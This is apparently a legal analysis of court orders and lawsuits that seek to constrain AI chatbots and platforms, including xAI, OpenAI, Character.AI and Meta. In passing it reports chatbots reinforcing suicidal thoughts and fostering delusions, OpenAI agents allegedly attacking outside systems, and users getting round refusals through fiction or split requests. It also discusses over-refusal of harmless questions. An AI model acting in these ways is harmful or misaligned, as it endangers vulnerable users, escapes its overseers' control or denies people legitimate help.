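The judgment's ban on undressing images legally protects only residents of the Netherlands, but it may also affect people elsewhere. Offlimits (2026) stated that the ruling "applies worldwide", because Grok does not check where its victims live. Blocking Dutch users would not be enough to comply, because someone in Brazil could upload a photograph of a woman in Utrecht. Unless xAI can work out where the people in photographs live, it has to apply the ban to everyone. Anthropic similarly had to withdraw two models from all its users when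 it could not sort them by nationality.

The judgment took effect immediately. The companies' confirmations go to Offlimits rather than to the court or the public. There appears to be no public report of an appeal, a penalty or how xAI complied.

A similar case is under way in London. Users prompted Grok to make sexualized images of Jess Asato, a Labour member of Parliament, after she publicly criticized Musk and Grok. In July 2026, she asked the High Court to require "effective and permanent technical measures" against such images (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). The court has not granted this request, and the phrase would need more detail before anyone could enforce it, since "effective" might mean one failure in a thousand attempts or one in a million. But a safeguard for one named person is easier to build than a general one, because xAI could compare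 uploaded photographs with pictures of Asato.

### Accuracy claims and face recognition

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that uses generative AI to summarize patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised that fewer than one in 100,000 summaries contained a "severe hallucination", meaning a serious invented statement. The Texas attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and may have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and signed an assurance of voluntary compliance in September 2024, with no fine.

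For five years, if Pieces advertises an accuracy figure, it must either explain what the figure means and how it calculated it, or hire an independent auditor and keep its claims consistent with the auditor's findings. It must also warn customers about known or foreseeable harmful uses of its products. The attorney general can ask for evidence of compliance.

The agreement covers advertising, so Pieces may sell software that makes more mistakes as long as it describes them honestly, even though an error in a patient's record can be dangerous. This duty is still useful because a company that has to publish its method cannot easily hide that it checked only a few hundred summaries. By the 3/*n* rule, an auditor would need to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error to support a claim of fewer than one in 100,000.

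The FTC's order against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, is the most detailed of these orders and settlements and the only one in which false alarms were the main harm. From 2012 to 2020 Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. According to the FTC's complaint, the system produced thousands of false matches. In one five-day period it matched one person's picture more than 900 times, in over 130 stores across the country. Employees followed innocent customers, told them to leave or searched them, including an 11-year-old girl. False matches were more common in neighborhoods where most residents were Black or Asian.

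The order, which Rite Aid agreed to in December 2023, bars the company from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid must also delete the pictures it collected and any models built from them. If it uses another automated system to identify customers by their bodies or voices, it must test the system for accuracy and bias before using it and regularly afterward, tell people when it adds them to a watchlist, and investigate their complaints. It must shut the system down if it cannot control the risks.

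These process duties are stronger than a bare duty to test because they lead to a consequence. There has been little chance to see whether they work, because Rite Aid closed its last stores in 2025. The company was already in bankruptcy when it signed, but the FTC still obtained the order with the bankruptcy court's approval.

### Deleting models, and undoing an order

The FTC had developed model deletion as a remedy in earlier cases, mostly about data that companies had obtained improperly. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, to destroy algorithms derived from Facebook users' data. Two years later it settled with Everalbum, the maker of the photo storage app Ever. The company had told users it would not apply face recognition to their pictures unless they switched the feature on. But the feature was on by default for most users, and the company used some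 of their photos to train a system that it sold to businesses.

Everalbum had to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts, the numerical face descriptions it had made without clear consent, and every model it had developed with them. It then had to confirm to the FTC in writing, under penalty of perjury, that it had deleted the models. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete algorithms trained on data from children who had used its Kurbo app without their parents' permission. In 2023 Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera business, agreed to delete models derived from customers' private videos that its staff had reviewed unlawfully.

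Ordering a company to delete a model takes away what it gained by breaking its promises. A fine might be less than the model is worth, and the company could then treat it as the price of the data. Deletion is easiest to justify when improper data make up most of the training set. If a company trained a large language model on trillions of words and one in a million came from children's chats, destroying the whole model would be disproportionate, and hundreds of millions of users would lose a product they rely on. A judge might reasonably order the company to delete the chats instead and leave them out of the next model.

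An agency can drop an order quickly, as the FTC did with Rytr, a small writing assistant. In 2024, the FTC complained that Rytr's feature for writing customer reviews filled them with details the user had never supplied. A user could ask for a review of a dog shampoo, for example, and get a story about a dog. Some subscribers generated thousands of reviews. Without admitting fault, Rytr agreed to stop selling any service for generating reviews or testimonials.

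Two of the five commissioners dissented. One, Andrew Ferguson, objected that the FTC had not shown that anyone had posted a fake review written with Rytr. He also argued that people could use the tool to draft honest reviews. He became chairman in January 2025. That December, following the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, the Commission set the order aside, concluding that the complaint had not established a violation and that the order burdened innovation.

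Ferguson had a point about the wording. Banning the entire feature blocked honest reviews along with fake ones, and a rule against inventing details would have dealt with the actual complaint. But the way the order ended shows a weakness of agency orders in general. FTC orders usually run for 20 years, yet this one lasted about a year because a new majority on the Commission could end it without any change to Rytr's product. By contrast, a company that wants to escape a court's decree has to persuade a judge that the facts or the law have changed significantly.

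### OpenAI's promises to California and Delaware

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, controlled by its nonprofit foundation. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, supervise charities and could have sued to stop the change, but they negotiated instead. OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with California, and Delaware stated that it did not object, subject to conditions.

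The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks and can halt a release. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair does not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings. OpenAI also promised California that it would keep working to reduce risks to teenagers, and agreed to notify the states of major changes in its governance.

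These commitments cover more powerful models than any of the orders above, but they came from the supervision of charities, not from ordinary litigation. Nobody had to prove that ChatGPT had harmed anyone, and no judge approved the terms. The commitments give the committee the power to decide that a model is too dangerous and specify what it may consider, but they don't define a safe model. Their value therefore depends mostly on whether the committee uses its power.

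### Character.AI

The best-known suit against a chatbot company ended without any public terms governing the company's conduct. Character.AI let users talk to invented characters, some of which presented themselves as therapists or doctors. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with one of the company's characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October, alleging that the chatbot had drawn him into a sexual and emotional relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. Families in Texas, Colorado and New York brought similar suits.

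Under this pressure the company introduced a separate model for teenagers in late 2024 and reports for parents the next year. In October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose access to open-ended chats by November 25. Until then they could chat for at most two hours a day, and the company would gradually lower that limit. Teenagers could still use other features, such as making stories and videos with the characters. The company also promised new age assurance tools.

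This measure was stricter than any of the court orders above because it removed the product's central feature for a whole age group. Character.AI also adopted it faster than Garcia could have obtained an injunction at trial. In January 2026 the company, its founders and Google agreed to settle with the families. They did not disclose the terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether they include any conduct requirements.

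Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026, and its safeguards went up for sale with the rest of the business. That month, forty attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy court. Several states had already been investigating the company. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) alleges that its chatbots exposed young users to sexual and violent content, encouraged them to take drugs and commit crimes, and helped hide all of this from their parents. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the states objected that the company's limits on minors were "not compulsory", were incomplete, and could be circumvented or reversed by a buyer.

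In November, 42 attorneys general opposed Character.AI's plan to auction its platform along with the private chats from more than 21 million US accounts, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). More than 2.1 million of those accounts, about one in ten, were registered to minors. The true number of children was probably higher, because that figure excludes those who gave a false birth date.

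A buyer won the auction in early December with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to the court's approval. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026), the company announced that the service would continue and that users' data would go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. Withholding children's existing chats answers part of the states' objection, but it does not stop the buyer from opening the chatbots to new teenage users.

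If Character.AI had made the same changes under a consent decree, the states could have asked a judge to punish the company for reversing them. The decree could also have required the company to report how many minors its age checks missed, which nobody outside the company knows. The parties could have written the decree to bind successors, as FTC orders commonly do, but the states might have had to fight to enforce that term, because bankruptcy law often lets a buyer acquire assets free of claims against the old owner. The bankruptcy judge still has to approve the sale, and could make the ban on open-ended chats with minors a condition of that approval, so that the buyer would be in contempt of court if it lifted the ban.

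## What are plaintiffs now asking courts to make chatbots do?

Plaintiffs suing OpenAI have asked judges for remedies ranging from warning labels to a halt on new models. No court appears to have granted any of these requests yet, but settlement talks will probably start from them.

### What Adam Raine's parents want

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. That August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that the chatbot validated Adam's suicidal thoughts and gave him technical details about methods. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

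The Raines want damages and an injunction. In Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint* (2025), they ask the court to order OpenAI to:

- verify the age of ChatGPT's users;
- require parental consent for minors and provide parental controls;
- end a conversation automatically "when self-harm or suicide methods are discussed";
- report to parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts;
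- build "hard-coded refusals" of questions about self-harm and suicide methods "that cannot be circumvented";
- warn users about psychological dependency;
- stop marketing ChatGPT to minors without safety disclosures;
- submit to quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

Most of this, including the audits, was already in the original complaint, as ABC7 Chicago's *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide* reported. An earlier passage of the amended complaint goes further than the final list, asking OpenAI to delete models and training data built from minors' conversations that it obtained without appropriate safeguards, and to keep auditable records of where its data come from. If OpenAI used such conversations to train its main models, the request would cover those models too.

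The Raines' request for an injunction depends entirely on their claim under California's Unfair Competition Law. They seek only money for their product liability, negligence and wrongful death claims. A private plaintiff can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only after losing money or property, so the Raines point to the monthly fee Adam paid for ChatGPT Plus. If the Unfair Competition Law claim failed, a jury could still award them millions of dollars, but OpenAI would not have to change anything.

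### The later private suits

Dozens of private plaintiffs have sued OpenAI. A San Francisco court is handling many of their cases together as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partner firms had filed a dozen complaints in California before adding four more in October 2026.

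Some of these plaintiffs ask for much less specific changes than the Raines do. Tech Justice Law (2025), in an amended complaint for Jacob Irwin, a ChatGPT user from Wisconsin, seeks damages and an order compelling "reasonable safeguards for consumers across all AI products". Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) also asks for "reasonable safeguards", a phrase too vague for an injunction.

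The newer cases also involve harms that the Raines' terms might not prevent. Tech Justice Law (2026) says ChatGPT drew 15-year-old Mathias Habib into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering and death was freedom. A safeguard that detects questions about suicide methods could miss months of such conversations. Two other plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say ChatGPT led them into psychosis. To prevent that, OpenAI would need to recognize a delusion developing over many sessions, even if no single message looks dangerous.

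### The state suits

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General asked for civil penalties of up to $10,000 per willful violation and a ban on the "acts and practices set forth above" that break the state's consumer-protection and nuisance laws. Florida's rule on injunctions, like the federal one, bars judges from defining forbidden conduct by referring to the complaint, so this request would need rewriting before a judge could grant it. The terms on children's data are much more specific. Before collecting data from a child under 13, OpenAI would have to notify the parents and get their verifiable consent. It would also have to let them review the data and refuse further use.

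Florida asked for more in September, when it filed a motion for a temporary injunction, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). The injunction would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails and bar minors in the state from using ChatGPT. The motion also targets the chatbot's human-like manner, including its first-person language, and its tendency to prolong conversations. As evidence, the state cites incidents in which OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, attacked outside computer systems. The state argued that OpenAI's leaders, by calling for regulation, "have asked the government to tie them to the mast".

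According to Downing (2026), in *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*, OpenAI said it had already paused training its most capable models the week before. OpenAI ended that pause on October 1, whereas an injunction would have lasted until a judge lifted it.

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix found that the states share outside lawyers and that their complaints contain large identical passages, but the requests differ. Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) reports that Iowa wants OpenAI to delete all data it has collected from the state's residents and to suspend new tests of advanced models until third parties verify its safeguards. Idaho wants OpenAI to test advanced models only in secure environments and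 to report any autonomous system that exceeds its controls. Nebraska seeks $50,000 for each violation of a state law on digital services for minors, while Idaho seeks $5,000 for each violation of its own law.

Texas followed on October 23 with a petition based on the state's deceptive-practices law and a law on children's online safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026). The state wants to ban ChatGPT for Texas minors, impose independent safety reviews and collect $10,000 per violation, WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims* (2026) reports. Klibanoff's *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (2026) notes that Paxton, the state's attorney general, was then running for the US Senate with money from Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI. Texas may still be right about ChatGPT, but an elected official, unlike a technical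 regulator, has political reasons to ask for a dramatic order.

The table sorts plaintiffs' main requests by kind of conduct term. The last row lists bans on access and development, which fit none of the five kinds described earlier.

| Kind of term | The Raines | The states |
|---|---|---|
| Output ban | Refuse questions about suicide and self-harm methods | Florida: no first-person language, no prolonging of chats |
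| Required feature or default | Age verification, parental controls, automatic endings, notices to parents, warnings | Iowa: age checks before collecting sensitive data |
| Performance threshold | None | None in Florida's complaint |
| Process duty | Quarterly audits, records of data sources | Texas: independent safety reviews; Idaho: incident reports |
| Deletion | Models and data built from minors' chats | Iowa: residents' data |
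| Ban on access or development | None | Florida and Texas: no minors on ChatGPT; Florida, Iowa and Idaho: limits on new models |

The requests to restrict development fit poorly with the rest of these suits. Consumer-protection law is mainly about how a company treats its customers, and an unreleased model has no customers. Iowa has tried to address this with a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some demands would restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can demonstrate their alignment with human values. There is no accepted test for such alignment, so a judge could not tell when OpenAI had met the condition. Idaho's proposal to confine tests to secure environments is more practical, because an outside firm can inspect a computer network.

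*Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026) reports that four nonprofits made a broader request in November, asking a court to freeze frontier AI development at five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### Can federal law stop the state cases?

No federal measure appears to have stopped them so far. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that a federal judge returned Florida's suit to state court in September. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but most of the claims against OpenAI rest on general consumer-protection statutes, which an executive order cannot repeal.

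OpenAI can still raise federal defenses in the state courts, most obviously Section 230 and the First Amendment. The First Amendment is a serious obstacle to barring minors from ChatGPT, since minors also have a right to receive information. Federal law on children's online privacy also forbids states to impose liability inconsistent with it, which may be why Florida copied the federal requirements so closely in its terms on children's data.

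Even if every claim survives, ten state courts could give OpenAI ten different sets of instructions. OpenAI could then apply the strictest terms everywhere or run different versions of ChatGPT in different states. The company says it would rather work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). This argument serves OpenAI's interests, but it has some merit, because a teenager barred from ChatGPT in Texas can use a rival chatbot instead.

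### Ending a conversation automatically

To carry out this request from the Raines, an engineer would run a classifier on every message and reply. When the classifier detected the forbidden subject, ordinary software would close the chat and show the number of a crisis line. Once triggered, the software would close the chat every time, whatever the model was about to write, but the classifier would sometimes miss the subject.

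The court would first have to decide what triggers the end of a conversation. The Raines' final list refers to discussion of "self-harm or suicide methods", while the earlier passage refers to "self-harm content", which could include a teenager's account of an old scar. The court would also have to say what happens next. Ending a conversation achieves little if the user can open a new one at once, and if OpenAI locks the account instead, someone has to decide for how long.

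A judge could easily tell whether OpenAI had obeyed in obvious cases, because an auditor can type messages from a fixed list and see whether the chat closes. Indirect statements are harder to check, because to find the ones the classifier missed, the auditor would have to read samples of real conversations that continued. Those conversations may be among the most private that OpenAI holds.

This term could hurt the people it is meant to protect. Someone who has told nobody else about suicidal thoughts may feel rejected when the chat closes. The classifier would also cut off grieving relatives, nurses and novelists. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). If the classifier wrongly cut off one user in a thousand each week, that would be 700,000 people.

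The Raines' own evidence supports a milder requirement. They cite an open letter in which clinicians recommended that ChatGPT answer suidical thoughts with a short message saying that it is not human and "cannot provide the support you need", along with the 988 crisis line number. In the text the Raines quote, the clinicians do not ask OpenAI to close the chat. A judge could require this message and still let the user reply, for instance to ask what happens when someone calls 988. The clinicians' message begins with "I", so Florida's requested ban on first-person language would need an exception for it.

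### A refusal that cannot be circumvented

Engineers can hard-code the text of a refusal but not when the model gives it. They would fine-tune the model to refuse questions about methods, and add a classifier that replaces harmful answers with a fixed message. Both depend on recognizing the request, which a user can disguise as fiction, put in another language or split into innocent-looking pieces.

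The Raines argue that OpenAI once had such a rule and dropped it. From 2022, its guidelines listed self-harm among the subjects that called for a refusal such as "I can't answer that". The *First Amended Complaint* describes these refusals as "absolute" and as "hard stops". In May 2024 OpenAI replaced the guidelines with the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave. Under the Model Spec, the model was supposed to let users feel heard and offer crisis resources, but not to "change or quit the conversation".

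That probably overstates the old rule. The guidelines defined self-harm as content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" it, which does not obviously cover a user who says he wants to die. The guidelines also read like instructions to people writing training examples, and such instructions cannot guarantee that a model will refuse. The Raines have a stronger point about the instruction not to quit the conversation, because following it could keep a model talking when the model should have directed the user to a person.

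If a court ordered a refusal that "cannot be circumvented", a single successful trick would prove that OpenAI had disobeyed, and OpenAI would probably be in contempt on the first day. It could never prove compliance by showing that tricks had failed. A workable order would give testers a fixed number of hours to try to get around the refusal, in both short and long conversations, and cap the share of their attempts that succeed. It would also cap wrongful refusals on a set of harmless questions.

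Those questions matter because information about methods overlaps with information about safety. A father may ask which medicines to lock away from his daughter, and a woman who has taken too many pills may ask whether she needs an ambulance. But this term would hurt fewer people than automatically ending conversations, since it withholds one kind of information and lets the conversation continue. The request is sensible once a numerical standard replaces "cannot be circumvented."

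### Reports to parents or the police

The Raines want OpenAI to tell parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts. OpenAI would need to know that the user is a minor, have a parent's current contact details, and recognize the suicidal thoughts. An engineer would combine age assurance, linked family accounts and a classifier, probably with staff who review each alert before sending it. These measures would not help a teenager who claims to be 25 or uses ChatGPT without an account.

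OpenAI could record when the classifier raised an alert and when the parent received it, so a judge could enforce a deadline, such as one hour. Checking for missed cases would again require someone to read conversations that raised no alert. The order would also have to define which suicidal thoughts trigger an alert, because they range from a passing wish to disappear to a plan for that night. If OpenAI had to report all of them, some parents would receive so many alerts that they stopped reading them.

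A notice to parents can save a child's life when they don't know that anything is wrong, as the Raines say they didn't. It can also endanger a child whose parent is violent or would throw out a gay son. Other teenagers might hide their thoughts or move to a chatbot that doesn't notify anyone. A reviewer should be able to contact another trusted adult or a crisis service instead, although this exception would make compliance harder to judge.

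Requiring reports to the police would extend the duty to adults and to threats against others. The case for reporting is strongest when a user describes a specific plan to kill someone. When a user appears suicidal, a false alarm could send armed officers to the home of someone who was writing a short story.

Such a duty would also raise a constitutional problem. Federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find, but does not require them to search for it. If a court ordered OpenAI to scan private chats and send the results to the police, a criminal defendant could argue that OpenAI had searched on the government's behalf without a warrant, and ask the judge to exclude the evidence.

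### A framework for drafting remedies

*Designing Technology Remedies*, a 2026 review of nearly 100 earlier remedies, gives lawyers a different list of things to request. Chapman and colleagues drew on Federal Trade Commission decrees, public health litigation, civil rights settlements and technology cases, and consulted attorneys general's offices, plaintiffs' lawyers and researchers. Half of the paper's authors work at Tech Justice Law, which filed several of the suits described above.

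The framework divides remedies into three groups. Prevention changes the product, for example by banning replies that use emotional manipulation to keep people talking, or by giving minors a default version that does not imitate a human. Mitigation gives users tools such as parental controls and ways to report harm. Governance changes how the company makes decisions, through a senior compliance officer, an independent monitor and access for outside researchers. Chapman and colleagues recommend combining all three, but they acknowledge that few people have used the safety tools on digital platforms. They put more trust in defaults, because most users never change them. As a precedent, they cite a settlement that required the video game company Epic Games to turn off voice and text chat for children by default.

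They leave out remedies that depend mainly on users' consent, because people who face constant requests for permission stop reading them. That reasoning counts against Iowa's request that OpenAI obtain informed consent before collecting sensitive information. They also leave out employee training, which appears throughout the Commission's decrees but has not been shown to improve product design. They could not agree on removing end-to-end encryption or disappearing messages.

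Like Florida's motion, the framework focuses on the features that keep people talking to a chatbot and trusting it. It does not recommend automatically ending conversations, fixed refusals or reports to parents. Its approach is more relevant to the Habib, Hill and Works cases, in which the alleged harm built up over months. But "emotional manipulation" is harder to define than a question about suicide methods, and a judge would need examples of forbidden replies to make a ban on it enforceable.

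Chapman and colleagues propose testing whether remedies work through user surveys by an independent organization and "universal-holdout" experiments, in which a company withholds product changes from a random group of users and later compares them with everyone else. Such an experiment could show, for example, whether a chatbot's new memory features make people lonelier. It is less suitable for testing a suicide safeguard, because the company would have to leave some users unprotected.

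Their proposal calls for metrics "responsive to the harms alleged in litigation". A plaintiff whose child died has no reason to allege that ChatGPT refuses too many questions, so a company could meet this requirement without counting over-refusals. The surveys could easily fill this gap by also asking users whether the chatbot had refused to answer a question they needed answered.

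## How did one judge decide what Meta must change?

While the suits against OpenAI are pending, a New Mexico judge has ruled on a similar list of requests against Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. He granted some, weakened others and refused the rest. His order of August 6, 2026 is mostly about social media, but it also forbids certain conversations with Meta's chatbots.

### Two trials

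Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, sued Meta in December 2023, alleging that the company had told the public its platforms were safe while knowing they exposed children to sexual exploitation. Judge Bryan Biedscheid of Santa Fe split the case into two phases, which he describes in the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

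The first phase was a jury trial in February and March 2026 on whether Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act by misrepresenting or concealing risks. The judge asked the jurors to count the New Mexicans under 18 who would not have used the platforms if Meta had properly informed them. They counted 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million.

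In the second phase, held in May without a jury, the judge had to decide whether Meta had created a public nuisance and, if so, how to abate it. He found that New Mexico had a youth mental health crisis, that Meta's platforms had contributed substantially to it, and that they had also helped adults sexually exploit children. For example, in a 2019 internal test, Meta found that teenagers made up 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who befriend children in order to abuse them. The judge also accepted an estimate by Zachary Ward, an expert witness, that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health problem that they would not have had without social media.

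Ward's estimate covers all social media, not just Meta's platforms, and does not separate the effects of individual features. Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics, said that the evidence for each design feature is weaker when researchers test it alone (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). The judge could therefore find that the platforms caused harm without knowing how much any single change would reduce that harm.

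The state's experts put the cost of repairing the harm at $3.7 billion over 15 years. *New Mexico AG seeks nearly $1 billion payment from Meta* (Bowling, 2026) reports that the state asked in June for $953 million as Meta's fair share. The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into an abatement fund, about three quarters of it for treatment, and gave the state five years to spend it. He reasoned that a 15-year fund would pay for harms that did not exist yet. He also reduced the sum because rivals such as Snapchat and TikTok share the blame, but he did not state what share he assigned to Meta. He found no earlier New Mexico case with an abatement fund, so he relied on decisions from elsewhere, including a California case against lead paint makers.

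### The polluting factory

Meta's lawyers compared the company to a factory that pollutes the air. They argued that a court may order the owner to stop the emissions and repair the harm, but may not demolish the factory, obstruct production or make the owner treat illnesses that the smoke did not cause. The judge accepted this comparison and used it against Meta, treating the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its product, and the harm to children as the pollution.

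He used the comparison to sort the state's requests. He would order Meta to reduce the pollution as long as it could go on making its product. Prokop (2026) reported in *Judge asks New Mexico, Meta to be ‘pragmatic’ as bench trial ends* that he had said much the same on the last day of the trial, when he told both sides that he was more comfortable changing the "mechanics of the platforms" than their content.

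The factory comparison fits a chatbot less well. Meta can turn off a notification without changing anyone's posts. A chatbot's product is its replies, and the same model produces both the useful and the harmful ones. A judge who treated ChatGPT as a factory could easily limit its notifications or hours of use, but limiting its replies would change the product itself.

### What the state asked for and what it got

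Before the second trial, the state said it wanted to "fundamentally restructure how Meta operates for children", according to KANW's *New Mexico Attorney General to propose mandated child safety protections* (2026). Its plans included bans on infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts, and autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. KVIA's *$375 Million landmark verdict against Meta; judge rejects request to postpone trial* (2026) reports that the plans also included a monthly limit of 90 hours for minors. The state also wanted Meta to detect 99% of new child sexual abuse images and to be 99% accurate in verifying that children on its platforms were at least 13, TechYes reports. Meta called the age requirement impossible and warned that it might withdraw its apps from New Mexico, according to Fox Business' *Meta threatens to pull Facebook and Instagram from New Mexico*.

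| Subject | What the state sought before or during the trial | What the judge ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for minors | 90 hours a month | 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram together |
| Notifications to minors | None late at night or during school | None from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., or from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on school days, with exceptions |
| New abuse images | Detect 99% | Improve the detection rate by at least 5% in five years |
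| Age checks | 99% accuracy at age 13 | Meta's own plan |
| Infinite scroll and autoplay | A ban | Nothing |
| Recommendation algorithms | A redesign | Nothing on their design |
| End-to-end encryption | A ban | Instagram must stay without it; Facebook and WhatsApp may keep it |
| Supervision | A child safety monitor | Written reports from Meta twice a year |

The judge had asked for "less maximalist" proposals, and the state changed some of its terms after the trial. Meta objected that the changes came too late and violated its due process right to a fair hearing. The state replied that it had followed the court's explicit guidance, according to MLex's *New Mexico AG defends post-trial submission in social media harm case* (2026).

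Several of the terms are easy to check. An auditor can use a dummy account to test the 90-hour monthly limit, which is about three hours a day, and the requirement that Meta hide "like" counts on minors' accounts unless a parent agrees to show them. Among New Mexico's teenagers, the heaviest 1% of Facebook users spend at least 290 minutes a day on it, or about 145 hours a month, so the limit would cut their use substantially. The judge did not explain why he chose 90 hours rather than 60 or 120, and a teenager could exceed the limit by using a second account with a false age.

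Someone at Meta must review every report of child sexual exploitation within 48 hours. Timestamps can prove that Meta met the deadline, but they don't show how well the reviewer handled the report.

To deal with false alarms, the judge also ordered Meta to have a person check each report of new abuse material before sending it. Meta sends tips about suspected abuse images to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes them to the police. A New Mexico commander testified that most of Meta's tips were "junk". Officers also needed a warrant to open about 75% of the tips for his state, because nobody at Meta had looked at them first.

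These false alarms burdened the state's own police, so the state had a reason to raise them at trial. Nobody in the case represented users whose harmless questions Meta's chatbots might refuse, and the order does not require Meta to count those refusals.

### The chatbot clause

Meta had spent much of the trial describing how teenagers get around its age checks. Yet when the subject turned to chatbots, the judge wrote, the company "expressed exasperated surprise" that people were not using them as intended. He held that Meta should have expected users to misuse them, and imposed two bans in paragraph 159. Meta must "prohibit and prevent":

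- New Mexico users under 18 from having romantic or sexualized interactions with its chatbots;
- adults in New Mexico from using a chatbot in a way that "simulates or discusses" a sexualized or romantic interaction with someone under 18.

Torrez has said that the settlement Meta reached with other states three weeks later does not include the first ban, according to Gioino (2026) in *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*.

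Meta could "prohibit" these conversations by adding a sentence to its terms of use, but to "prevent" them it must stop them from happening. The order does not specify how many failures the court will tolerate. In March 2024, Instagram had 195,453 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico. Suppose a tenth of them each hold ten conversations a month with a Meta chatbot. Even if Meta's safeguards failed in only one conversation in 10,000, Meta would violate the order, read literally, about 20 times a month.

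The judge also left "romantic" undefined. A 15-year-old who asks a chatbot to read Romeo's lines while she rehearses Juliet's is probably having a romantic interaction in the literal sense. If she asks how to tell a classmate that she likes him, she is only talking about romance, but a cautious classifier might block both conversations.

The ban on adults simulating such interactions is sensible, but the word "discusses" is too broad. It could cover a father asking how to talk to his son about a first girlfriend, or a woman describing abuse she suffered as a child. The judge almost certainly didn't mean to silence them, but the order contains no exception for people seeking help or advice. Since Meta risks a penalty only for conversations it allows, its safest choice is to refuse all such conversations. Removing "discusses" and adding a ban on content that sexualizes minors would protect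 children without blocking these conversations.

The clause is also unclear about which users and products it covers. The limits on notifications apply to accounts that Meta knows or estimates to belong to minors, but the chatbot clause applies to anyone under 18, so Meta could be in breach over a 15-year-old it had reasonably taken for an adult. Elsewhere in the judgment, the judge excluded WhatsApp from his abatement orders because it does not recommend content or strangers to its users. But Meta also offers its chatbot inside WhatsApp. A teenager who cannot flirt with the chatbot on Instagram may therefore be able to do so on WhatsApp, unless an appeals court reads "Meta's artificial intelligence chatbots" as overriding the exclusion.

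The judge repeatedly cited the First Amendment when he refused to change what users see on Facebook and Instagram, but he did not mention it in his three paragraphs on chatbots. A ban on romantic conversation is a rule about content. Governments have more power to keep sexual material from minors than to keep romance from them, so Meta's best argument on appeal is probably against the word "romantic". Section 230 would probably help Meta less than the First Amendment.

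### Why the judge refused the rest

The judge called the state's proposals on algorithms "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". Testimony from Arvind Narayanan, an expert on recommendation algorithms, helps explain why. He said Meta could program its algorithms to pursue educational goals or users' well-being, or ask people more often what they truly value. These are reasonable aims for a designer, but a judge could not tell when Meta had done enough to avoid a penalty.

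The judge restricted one output of the algorithms. He forbade Meta to recommend a minor's account to any adult not already connected to it, because he had found that the greatest danger of sexual exploitation came from recommending adults and teenagers to each other. Meta can decide how to rewrite the software, and an auditor can check the result by looking for minors among the recommendations to an adult test account. The same approach would suit chatbots, because an order that specifies a recognizable output is much easier to enforce than one that requires a company to optimize for well-being.

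The judge refused to appoint a monitor for similar reasons. In his analogy, an ordinary monitor measures a factory's pollution against a fixed limit, while the state's monitor would also have chosen the pollutants, set the limits and decided whether the factory had to make something else. He left open the option of appointing a monitor later for any specific term that causes repeated disputes.

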